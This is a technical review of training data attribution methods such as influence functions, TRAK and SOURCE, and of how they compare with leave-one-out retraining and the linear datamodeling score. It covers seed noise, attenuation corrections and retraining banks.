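With only 40 training images, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.3 by chance, so many of the MNIST correlations are weak evidence of any relationship. Each correlation also describes a single test image, so it is hard to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the image. Weight decay did not consistently raise the correlations. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, removing weight decay lowered LeNet's correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised VGG13's from 0.63 to 0.73.

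The worst results came from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs. For two test images on a ResNet-50, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues suspected that the retraining results were unreliable, so they trained the original model for the same two extra passes through the data without deleting anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by as much as 0.679, so the first image's retraining result probably reflected the extra training more than the missing photograph.

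Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues continued training from the finished weights in all these experiments, because retraining from scratch takes too much computation even for moderately sized models. To justify this, they compared the two procedures. The resulting weights differed little, and the influence estimates correlated about equally well with both. Later work found networks for which the starting point mattered a good deal.

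### Where the gap comes from

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They started with retraining from scratch and moved towards the influence function one change at a time, measuring how much each change affected the network's outputs.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) and continuing from the finished ones (a warm start). If the loss has only one minimum, both procedures lead there. The loss of a large network has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. One training example moves *a* to 1, and another moves *b* to 1. If the second example is missing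 from the beginning, *b* stays at 0. If a researcher deletes that example after training and then continues, *b* stays at 1, because nothing pushes it back. The example's true effect on *b* is 1, but the warm start gives 0.

The influence estimate is also 0, because the finished model fits the example perfectly and the example's gradient is therefore 0. Differentiating exactly through a long training run would give nearly the same answer. The example would still eventually bring b to 1 if its weight in the loss were halved, so a derivative taken at full weight is almost useless for predicting the effect of deleting the example.

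The proximity gap comes from damping. For the model fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, removing 10 lowers the fitted value from 4 to 2.5 without damping but only to 3 with a damping constant of 0.4.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose the model stopped at a fit of 3 on its way up to 4. If a researcher now deletes 10 and continues training, the fit settles at 2.5, an apparent effect of −0.5. But continuing with all five numbers would have raised the fit to 4, so the extra training accounts for +1 and the deletion for −1.5. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than leave-one-out retraining to the extent that they exclude it. The researcher could also remove it by continuing training for the same number of steps with the example still in the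 data and comparing the two results.

The remaining two parts are errors in calculation. The linearisation error comes from using a linear approximation to estimate the effect of removing the example completely, and the solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts of the difference by deleting 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They tested linear classifiers, fully connected networks, an autoencoder, four convolutional networks and a small transformer language model. All five parts were small for the linear classifiers. For the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference, and the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. Non-convergence was the largest gap for the transformer, which was trained for only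 ten passes through its data because it overfitted after a few.

This suggested that influence functions were estimating something fairly accurately, but that it wasn't the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues defined it and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the small adjustment that a damped influence function approximates, in which the trained network fits one example worse while its weights and outputs stay close to what they were. For trained weights θₛ and an example z, the PBRF gives the weights θ that minimise

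(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here h(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ, and L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The minus sign in front of L means that the minimisation favours weights that fit z worse, and the last term is the damping. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output has moved from the old one:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

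where Lᵢ(y) is the loss on training example i when the output is y. For squared error, written ½(y − t)² for a target t, this is simply ½(y − yₛ)². For squared error and cross-entropy, using Dᵢ amounts to replacing the training labels with the network's own predictions. The unfinished network is then already at a minimum, so any movement comes from the example and not from further training.

In the model that stopped at 3, with no damping, the PBRF for removing 10 gives a fit of 1.25, a change of −1.75. Deleting 10 and continuing training changes the fit by −0.5. The influence function, calculated at 3, predicts a change of −1.4. This is much closer to the PBRF's change, and the remaining difference of 0.35 is linearisation error.

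The same pattern appeared when Bae and colleagues compared the methods on real networks trained on MNIST. They correlated the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the results of three procedures. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
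| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The Pearson correlations with the PBRF were between 0.81 and 0.99, including 0.93 for LeNet, which had the lowest Spearman correlation. Each correlation is imprecise because only 20 examples were deleted per network, but the correlations with retraining from scratch are close to zero for all five networks. The starting point also made a large difference for AlexNet, contrary to the defence Basu and colleagues offered for their shortcut. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Basu and colleagues deleted the top-scored examples, while Bae and colleagues deleted random ones, whose true effects are smaller and harder to rank.

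The influence function matches the PBRF closely partly because Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF to include the warm start, the damping and the unfinished training. Only linearisation and solver errors separate the two. A high correlation shows that these errors are small, but not that the PBRF is the quantity a researcher needs. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't depend on predicting an exact retraining result. Someone who plans to delete data and train a new model does need to predict that result, so the relevant correlations for them are in the table's left-hand column.

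Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate how the existing network would respond to a small adjustment against one example. Researchers had instead been asking which network training would have produced without that example. The estimates are also most accurate for single examples. When Bae and colleagues deleted a larger share of the data, the linearisation error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply.

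### When the seed matters more than the example

Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Averaging the loss over n examples multiplies each example's loss by 1/n, so the effect of one example on the weights shrinks as the data set grows, but the differences caused by the starting weights and the order of the data may not. The true effect of one example can therefore be smaller than the difference between two runs with different seeds, as in the earlier estimate for a single piece of bad advice.

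Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether each training image had an effect on each test image that they could distinguish from noise. They trained image classifiers on only 150 images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, so that they could retrain without each one in turn. For each condition they trained ten models with different seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the training image made no difference. Researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05.

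When the starting weights varied, the average p-value for real leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the order of the data varied, it fell to 0.025 and 0.487. So most of the noise on MNIST came from the starting weights, but on CIFAR-10 the order of the data alone was enough to hide most effects. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, varying only the order of the data. They trained only a small set of added weights in it, about as many as a three-layer convolutional network has. The transformer was noisier, with an average p-value on MNIST of 0.786, compared with 0.370 for the convolutional network.

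These p-values are somewhat hard to interpret. The test treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent observations, which they are far from being, and this biases the p-values downward. Matching the models' seeds could have reduced the noise, and not doing so biases the p-values upward. The general finding is still credible because the noise was large even in data sets of a few hundred images, where each image should have mattered much more than in a full-sized data set.

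The estimators did badly on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST many times from different starting weights, then averaged the scores from influence functions and two kinds of gradient similarity over the models. None of the averages correlated with the average result of leave-one-out retraining. They did correlate with the change in loss after one extra training step on the example being scored, which fits Bae and colleagues' finding that the estimates describe a small adjustment to an existing model.

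Except for cosine similarity between gradients, the estimators predicted which pairs of training and test images had noisy effects. Some pairs had consistent effects across seeds, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for such pairs. Identifying them requires repeating the calculation over several models. Cosine similarity gave nearly the same scores whatever the seed, with an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST when the starting weights varied. The true effects were much less stable, so a developer who trusted this method because of its consistency would be overconfident in it.

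Mlodozeniec and colleagues want attribution to target the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They see low leave-one-out correlations as a sign of a weak signal, not necessarily of a flaw in influence functions. Under their approach, a researcher can compare the distributions with and without an example in several ways. Comparing their averages gives the usual F(D) − F(D without G), and comparing their variances shows whether the example makes training more or less repeatable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

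Without retraining, a researcher can estimate how removing an example would change the distribution of a model's outputs. The researcher trains several models on the full data, shifts each one by its own estimated response to losing the example, and compares the shifted outputs with the originals. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. After they removed a group of examples, the retrained models' outputs were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance of the output but hardly change its average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

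They also gave a new mathematical justification for influence functions that doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. They proved that if gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate settles into any local minimum, then under some further conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training, and the flat component made almost no difference. So an influence function can reasonably estimate how each trained model would shift, even in a network whose loss has many minima.

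The theorem is about the derivative and doesn't establish how accurately the derivative predicts the effect of a full deletion. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. When one example is removed from a large data set, that is weak evidence by itself, because the distribution barely changes and a prediction of no change would also be close. Testing whether a method can identify which examples matter is more demanding and still takes many runs.

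### One row in 2.4 million

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested the effect of replacing a single training example during language model pretraining. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 small from scratch, each for 9,536 steps on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each step used a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, so a run covered about 2.4 million rows. At step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one row in the batch.

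The experiment had four conditions, each run with the same eight seeds. In the first, the new row contained a 194-token passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist. In the second, the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training text. The third used 194 tokens of random characters. The rest of the row was identical in these three conditions. The fourth condition, the twin, kept the original row. The four runs with the same seed were matched runs. Speck and Shepard checked that the runs' weights were bit-identical at step 199, and the computation was deterministic from then on.

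To see whether the models learned the passages, the researchers measured each passage's cross-entropy, the average loss per token, in the model trained on it and in the model trained on the other passage. Fifty steps after the replacement, the model trained on a passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.044 nats for the Nicol passage. A nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.04 nats makes a typical token about 4% more probable. The loss was lower with all eight seeds for both passages.

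By the final step, the differences were 0.0095 nats for Harrington (p = 0.25) and −0.0093 for Nicol (p = 0.71), and neither was statistically significant. The Harrington null result is more informative because that test had a smaller minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. It was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage, so the experiment would probably have detected the original difference of 0.039 if it had persisted. For the Nicol passage it was 0.079, well above the original 0.044, so the experiment could have missed that effect even if it had persisted in full. Speck and Shepard had not planned these passage measurements in advance, and they used only one pair of fluent passages.

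They had registered a different main test, which compared how far the Harrington and Nicol models ended up from their twins. The measure was the loss barrier, the highest rise in loss along a straight line between the final weights of two models. The difference between the conditions was 0.007, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032, so this test did not detect a difference either.

The replaced row changed the models, but mostly in ways unrelated to its content. By the end of training, the distance in weight space between a model with a replaced row and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the fluent passages did. But the loss barrier between the twins was only 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds, which suggests that the twins still behaved very similarly. Weight distance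 is therefore a poor measure of an example's influence on behaviour.

Matching the seeds doesn't remove noise. The gap in training loss between a model and its twin dropped at first, then grew to about 0.01 near step 300, and was still about 0.0015 at the end. The curve was much the same whether the row contained prose or random characters. At the final step, a model's loss on a passage it had never seen differed from its twin's by 0.052 nats, one of the clearest differences at that point. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift common to all the models with a replaced row. A simple comparison of runs with and without an example can mistake such drift for the effect of the example's content. Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing two models that each had a replaced row.

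These results matter for any score computed from the final checkpoint. An influence function uses the passage's gradient at the final weights, which describes how training on the passage at that point would change the model. In the experiment, the model trained on the passage once, more than 9,300 steps earlier, and most or all of the measured effect was gone by the end. A rare passage that the final model still predicts badly has a large gradient, so an influence function could easily assign it a substantial effect that no longer exists. Speck and Shepard did not run any estimators, so the size of this error is unknown.

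TracIn would make a different mistake. If one of its checkpoints came soon after step 200, TracIn would count the early learning in full, while unrolling and SOURCE should discount it. A score near zero would be right for the Harrington passage if the question is about the finished model, but a researcher studying what the model learned during training would want the score to reflect the earlier effect.

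Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples gives a model much less time to forget, so one example of bad advice may well keep more of its effect than one row in a long pretraining run. Speck and Shepard replaced a row at only one step, so their experiment can't show how late an example has to appear for its effect to last until the end of training.

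## How the linear datamodeling score is computed and where it errs

Deleting one training example usually changes a model less than changing the random seed does. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with TRAK, gets around this by leaving out half of the data at once. It compares the outputs predicted from attribution scores for many random subsets of the training data with the outputs of models trained on those subsets. An LDS of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets perfectly, and an LDS near 0 means they do no better than chance.

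### Why random halves replaced single removals

Retraining on random halves of the data produces a far larger signal than removing single examples. Suppose each of n training examples has a fixed effect on the measured output and the effects add up. The variance of the output across random halves is then about n/4 times its variance across single removals. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that factor is about 12,500. If the seed adds the same amount of noise in both experiments, five seeds per random half give as clear a signal as 62,500 seeds per single removal. Real effects don't just add up, so this is only a rough guide.

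Bae and colleagues, who used LDS to test SOURCE, varied the fraction of the data in each subset. Every method's score dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example. Single examples can still have a measurable effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that predicted and actual leave-one-out effects agreed for their concrete-strength network, even without matched seeds, but only after they trained a very large number of models for each removed example.

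Retraining on random halves of the data can also detect effects that removing a single example misses. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard, partly because deleting an exact copy of the test example may hardly change the model's prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it trained on at least one of two identical examples and 0 otherwise. Across random halves, the average output is 1 when the first copy is present and about 0.5 when it is absent, because the second copy is then also missing about half the time.

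### The procedure

Park and colleagues computed LDS as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all the same size. They drew 100 subsets, each with half of the examples.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, record the measured output for every query, and average it over the R models. They used five seeds.
3. For each query, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
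4. For each query, calculate the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged outputs. Then average the correlations over all the queries. They used 2,000.

This takes M × R training runs, or 500 with these settings. Extra queries add little compute, since every trained model can process all of them. The protocol has changed little since 2023. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, also uses random halves, with 100 subsets for most models and 64 for image-generating diffusion models.

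In a small example, the training data consists of four groups, A, B, C and D, which an attribution method scores 3, 2, 1 and −1. A researcher trains a model on each of the six possible pairs of groups and measures the output for one query.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
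| B and C | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| A and D | 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C and D | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 |

The differences between the predicted and actual ranks are 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. With six subsets, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 8 / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77

Better scores could close only about half of the gap between an LDS of 0.77 and 1. When A is in the training set, adding D gives a higher output than adding C (0.7 against 0.6), but when B is there instead, adding C gives the higher output (0.5 against 0.2). A method that adds up fixed scores has to rank C and D the same way in both cases, so it can't match both results. Raising A's score from 3 to 5 would put the pair AD above BC and bring the correlation to 0.89, and no other set of fixed scores does better.

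Park and colleagues make the more general point that no additive method can reach a high LDS if the measured output is far from a linear function of which examples are in the training set. They therefore measure the log-odds of the right answer, which is closer to linear than the loss. For the same reason, they removed a function that flattened large outputs near the end of the BERT model they trained on QNLI, a data set for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. This raised the LDS. Bae and colleagues kept the function, so the two sets of QNLI results are not directly comparable.

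### Noise in the retrained models

With a limited number of seeds, LDS comes out too low. A researcher never observes F(S), the average output over all seeds, only an average over R of them, which still contains some noise. The noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. It does add to the variance of the outputs, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The result, as Vary and colleagues show, is

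observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Statisticians call this attenuation. Charles Spearman, who gave his name to the rank correlation, described it in 1904. Training on more subsets doesn't help, since every subset's output is equally noisy.

The formula applies to the Pearson correlation. With Vary and colleagues' median λ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would appear to have these correlations:

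| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the usual five seeds on CIFAR-10, λ/R is 0.686, and 0.50 divided by √1.686 is 0.385. These figures are approximate because λ varies by query and LDS averages correlations across queries.

Attenuation makes it hard to compare results from different experiments. In the table, the same method seems to work much better on QNLI than on CIFAR-10, although its true correlation is 0.50 on both. Differences in R have a similar effect. Bae and colleagues trained 20 models per subset on CIFAR-10, against Park and colleagues' five, and they chose the largest R their computing resources allowed because they noticed that LDS rose with it. Comparing two methods on the same retrained models is safer, because for any one query the noise shrinks both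 methods' correlations by the same factor. After averaging over queries, the order could still change if one method does better on the noisier queries.

Researchers usually report confidence intervals computed by resampling the subsets. These intervals show how much LDS would vary with a different set of subsets, but they don't account for attenuation, so an interval can be narrow and still lie entirely below the true value.

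Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from random seeds and correct for it. They train R models (at least two) with different seeds on each subset, calculate the variance between those models' outputs, and average it over all the subsets. Dividing this average by R gives the noise variance left in the averaged outputs, which they subtract from the variance of those outputs. For example, if the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3.43, averages over two seeds have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. The differences between the paired models give an estimate of 3.43 for the noise variance, and subtracting half of that from 2.715 recovers the signal variance of 1.

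The corrected estimate needs only two seeds per subset, so a researcher can spend the remaining runs on more subsets. With simple averaging, extra seeds reduce the attenuation but leave fewer subsets for the same number of runs. In Vary and colleagues' error bounds, the error of simple averaging shrinks at best with the cube root of the number of runs, while the corrected estimate's error shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many runs with simple averaging and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than simple averaging with 20.

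A researcher may still want the usual five-seed LDS, despite its bias, to compare a new method with published results. Vary and colleagues estimate it from two seeds per subset by first estimating the noise-free correlation, then applying the attenuation expected from five seeds. Across their three data sets, this matched the accuracy of training five models per subset with about two to five times fewer training runs, which would cut the standard 500 runs to between 100 and 250.

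The correction has some limits. When the noise dwarfs the signal, the estimated signal variance can come out close to zero or negative. Vary and colleagues therefore never let it fall below a quarter of the observed variance, which leaves some attenuation in place for queries where λ/R is more than 3. They also have to convert the corrected Pearson correlation into a Spearman correlation, using the formula

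Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2)

The formula turns 0.50 into 0.48 and 0.385 into 0.37. It is exact only if the predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The GPT-2 outputs clearly did not meet this condition, and averaging over more seeds made the mismatch worse. But across 220 combinations of data set, method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the average error was below 0.006, which is small compared with the attenuation on CIFAR-10.

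### Bias from too few subsets

The Spearman correlation also tends to be too low when the number of subsets is small. It depends on ranks, and a subset's rank comes from comparing it with each of the other subsets in the sample. The calculation multiplies the predicted rank by the actual rank, so some of the terms compare the subset with the same other subset twice, once by prediction and once by output. These terms measure Kendall's tau, a different rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share that it gets wrong. The average result over many samples of M subsets is

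((M − 2) × Spearman + 3 × Kendall) / (M + 1)

Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than the Spearman correlation, so it lowers the result. If the predictions and outputs are jointly normal and the true Spearman correlation is 0.50, Kendall's tau is about 0.35. The average result is then about 0.41 with four subsets, 0.49 with 32 and 0.495 with 100. With the standard 100 subsets, the bias is tiny compared with the attenuation on CIFAR-10, so it matters mainly when using fewer subsets.

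The correction, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, reverses the formula:

corrected Spearman = ((M + 1) × observed Spearman − 3 × observed Kendall) / (M − 2)

In the example with four groups, the method orders 12 of the 15 pairs of subsets correctly and 3 incorrectly, so Kendall's tau is 0.6. The six subsets are all the possible halves of the four groups, so the score of 0.77 needs no correction. If they were random draws from a much larger collection, the corrected score would be (7 × 0.771 − 3 × 0.6)/4, or 0.90.

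The change from 0.77 to 0.90 suggests how unreliable the result is with one query and six subsets. Averaging over many queries removes most of the random error, but not a bias that has the same direction for every query. Vary and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries and found that this bias accounted for most of the error. After correcting it, they needed only 32 subsets to match the ordinary calculation's accuracy with 96. Even with four subsets, the typical error was 3.2%.

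These results make using only a few subsets look somewhat better than it is. Vary and colleagues averaged the outputs for each subset over 40 seeds, so four subsets still took 160 training runs. They also measured the error against the ordinary LDS on a fixed collection of 300 subsets, which differs slightly from the LDS over all possible halves of the training data.

### Noise in the attribution scores

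The attribution scores contain noise too. Influence functions computed on two models with different seeds give different scores. TRAK also depends on the random matrix that compresses the gradients, and EK-FAC on the labels that it samples to estimate the curvature. Averaging the scores of an attribution ensemble reduces this noise. If c is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the predictions, the correlation for an ensemble of E members is roughly

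correlation with unlimited members / √(1 + c/E)

The formula for noise in the attribution scores has the same form as the attenuation formula for noise in the retrained models. But noise in the retrained models only makes a good method look worse than it is, while noise in the scores makes the method's predictions worse, and this affects any developer who uses a single model's scores.

A researcher can use the formula to forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. Two members of an ensemble share the same signal, so half the variance of the difference between their predictions estimates the noise variance. If c is 1 and an ensemble of two has a correlation of 0.40, the forecast for ten members is 0.40 × √(1.5/1.1), or 0.47, and no ensemble would exceed 0.49. A researcher could use these forecasts to decide whether to train eight more models.

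Vary and colleagues compared such forecasts with the measured LDS of larger ensembles. Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, except for the version of TRAK that uses one model per member, whose scores on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that the forecast needed five members. The formula describes a typical ensemble of a given size, so an unlucky choice of members could still do noticeably worse than the forecast.

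### Retraining banks

Half-size training runs use most of the compute. Based on Park and colleagues' timings for datamodels, one run on a single A100 GPU takes about half a minute for CIFAR-10, 9 minutes for QNLI and 17.5 minutes for ImageNet. At those speeds, the standard 500 runs take about four hours, three days and six days, respectively.

Researchers need to do this only once for each model and data set, because the retrained outputs don't depend on the attribution method. Vary and colleagues published the outputs of their retrained models as three "retraining banks":

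| Bank | Random halves | Seeds per half | Training runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

At Park and colleagues' speeds, the CIFAR-10 bank would take about 100 hours on one A100 and the QNLI bank about 49 days. Vary and colleagues have enough seeds to calculate a reference value from some and use the rest to test how close an estimate that needs less compute comes to it. To check the GPT-2 bank, they computed a five-seed LDS for EK-FAC and got 0.464, compared with a previously published 0.468.

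Software libraries offer similar savings. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) published trained models along with its library of attribution methods, because some tests need hundreds or thousands of retrainings. In another library, quanda, LDS takes the most computation of any benchmark, according to the documentation page *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*. The benchmark's published versions include 100 subset models to download, and the documentation recommends storing their outputs and reusing them for every attribution method. A researcher who trains new subset models can run them in parallel on separate machines.

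A bank is useful only for the model and data set it came from, so using LDS to choose the damping for an influence function on a new model requires a new bank. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says this takes too much compute to be practical. Training a text-to-image model that produces minimally meaningful pictures takes about 8 GPU-days, according to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), so the 64 retrainings that researchers often use would take more than 500 GPU-days. Fine-tuning on the 5,900 examples of bad career advice takes much less compute, but a standard LDS for that experiment would still take 500 runs, or 1,200 with 12 seeds per subset.

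### What the score doesn't measure

LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of effects. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves it unchanged. When the model is just the mean of a set of numbers, summed influence scores understate the effect of removing any half of the numbers by the same factor, so their LDS is still 1. A developer who wants to know how much bad advice to delete to bring a misalignment rate from 45% to 5% needs the sizes, and a high LDS is not evidence that the method gets them right.

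LDS doesn't test whether an example helps or hurts, either. All the subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every score adds the same amount to every prediction. In the example with the four groups, changing the scores from 3, 2, 1 and −1 to 103, 102, 101 and 99 leaves the predicted ranks and the rank correlation of 0.77 the same. But it changes group D's score from negative to positive. To find out which sign is right, a researcher would have to compare training sets of different sizes.

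LDS also leaves out interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models of how the output depends on the training set can give every example the same individual score and still make different predictions. LDS uses only the sums of individual scores, so it gives both models the same value. A datamodel with a separate term for each pair of groups could predict all six outputs in the four-group example exactly, but its LDS could not exceed 0.89. Evaluating such a model requires correlating its full predictions with the outputs.

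LDS uses models trained on random subsets of the data, whereas a developer chooses specific data to remove. Suppose an estimator ranks 1,180 of the 5,900 pieces of bad advice as the most influential. A random half of the data contains about 590 of them, and 95% of random halves contain between roughly 560 and 620. The models used to compute LDS would therefore almost certainly not include one trained without that group, so using LDS to judge the effect of removing it means extrapolating far from the training sets tested.

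In a separate test, Bae and colleagues took 100 images or texts that a model classified correctly. For each one, they removed the training examples with the highest attribution scores, retrained, and checked whether the model now got the answer wrong. With six removal sizes and three seeds, this took up to 1,800 runs for each attribution method. Most of these runs can't be reused for another method, because each method chooses different examples to remove. This test and the LDS can also rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS, but it was the best at finding training images whose removal changed the model's answer.

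An LDS applies to one subset size, usually half the training data. Park and colleagues also checked TRAK with 75% subsets of CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Queries with a high LDS at 50% generally also had a high LDS at 75%. They got lower scores overall at 75%, at least partly because they trained only one model per subset. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of methods usually stayed the same across subset sizes. Neither result shows how accurately a method predicts the effect of removing 50 of 5,900 examples, where the signal is much weaker and the random seed matters more.

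Very large removals can fail for a different reason. *Concept-TRAK* gives the example of CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits in which many attributes appear in more than half of the images. A model trained on a random half still sees thousands of images with such an attribute and learns it well. The effect on the model's output can stay small until enough of those images are removed, then increase sharply. Adding up per-image scores can't reproduce that threshold, and if the threshold lies beyond 50% removal, training on random halves won't reveal it.

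## How well the estimators score against retrained models

Published linear datamodeling scores for language models range from about zero to 0.98. The score is a rank correlation, so its square is roughly the share of variance in the retrained models' ranks that the predictions explain. That share is 4% for a score of 0.2, 20% for 0.45 and 81% for 0.9.

It may be easier to consider which of two random halves of the training data will produce the model with the higher output. A random guess is right half the time. The table shows how often a choice based on attribution scores would be right if predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The last column shows how much uncertainty remains about the output of a model trained on one half once the prediction for it is known.

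| Score | Rank variance explained | Two random halves put in the right order | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 57% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% | 42% |

Suppose the misalignment rate of models retrained on random halves of the training data has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Predictions that score 0.2 would leave a standard deviation of 2.9 points unexplained, and predictions that score 0.9 would leave 1.3 points.

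A method with a low score can still help choose which examples to delete. If the effects of examples add up, the score is about equal to the correlation between the attribution scores and the true effects of single examples. Deleting the top-ranked fifth of the data with a method that scores 0.2 should then improve on deleting a random fifth by about 20% as much as a perfect ranking would. That may be enough to weaken a behaviour, though it would leave most of the responsible examples in place.

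### The three standard settings

Park and colleagues tested TRAK in 2023 on image classifiers, including a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and on BERT fine-tuned for QNLI. When Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE in 2024, their tests included GPT-2 small fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2. Each test needs hundreds of training runs, so the models were small for their time. Vary and colleagues followed the same recipes for their retraining banks, with these training sets and EK-FAC ensembles:

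| Setting | Data in each subset | Training | Largest EK-FAC ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 25,000 of 50,000 images | 24 passes from random weights | 30 models |
| BERT on QNLI | 25,000 of 50,000 examples | 20 passes from pretrained weights | 20 models |
| GPT-2 small on WikiText-2 | 2,328 of 4,656 passages | 3 passes from pretrained weights | 10 models |

On WikiText-2, EK-FAC averaged over ten models scored 0.464 against outputs averaged over five seeds, which agrees with the earlier published score. The best-known influence function for language models therefore explains a little over a fifth of the rank variance in one of the easier settings. Removing the effect of seed noise would raise the score only to about 0.48.

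The same method on the same model can also score much lower. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on their open-source attribution library, fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText with settings taken from Ilyas and Engstrom's work on MAGIC. They compared four methods on 50 queries, using 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Score | Rank variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
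| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.983 | 97% |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.387 | 15% |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint | 0.257 | 7% |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 3% |

Methods that use more of the training run score better. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full differentiation through training that the available compute allows.

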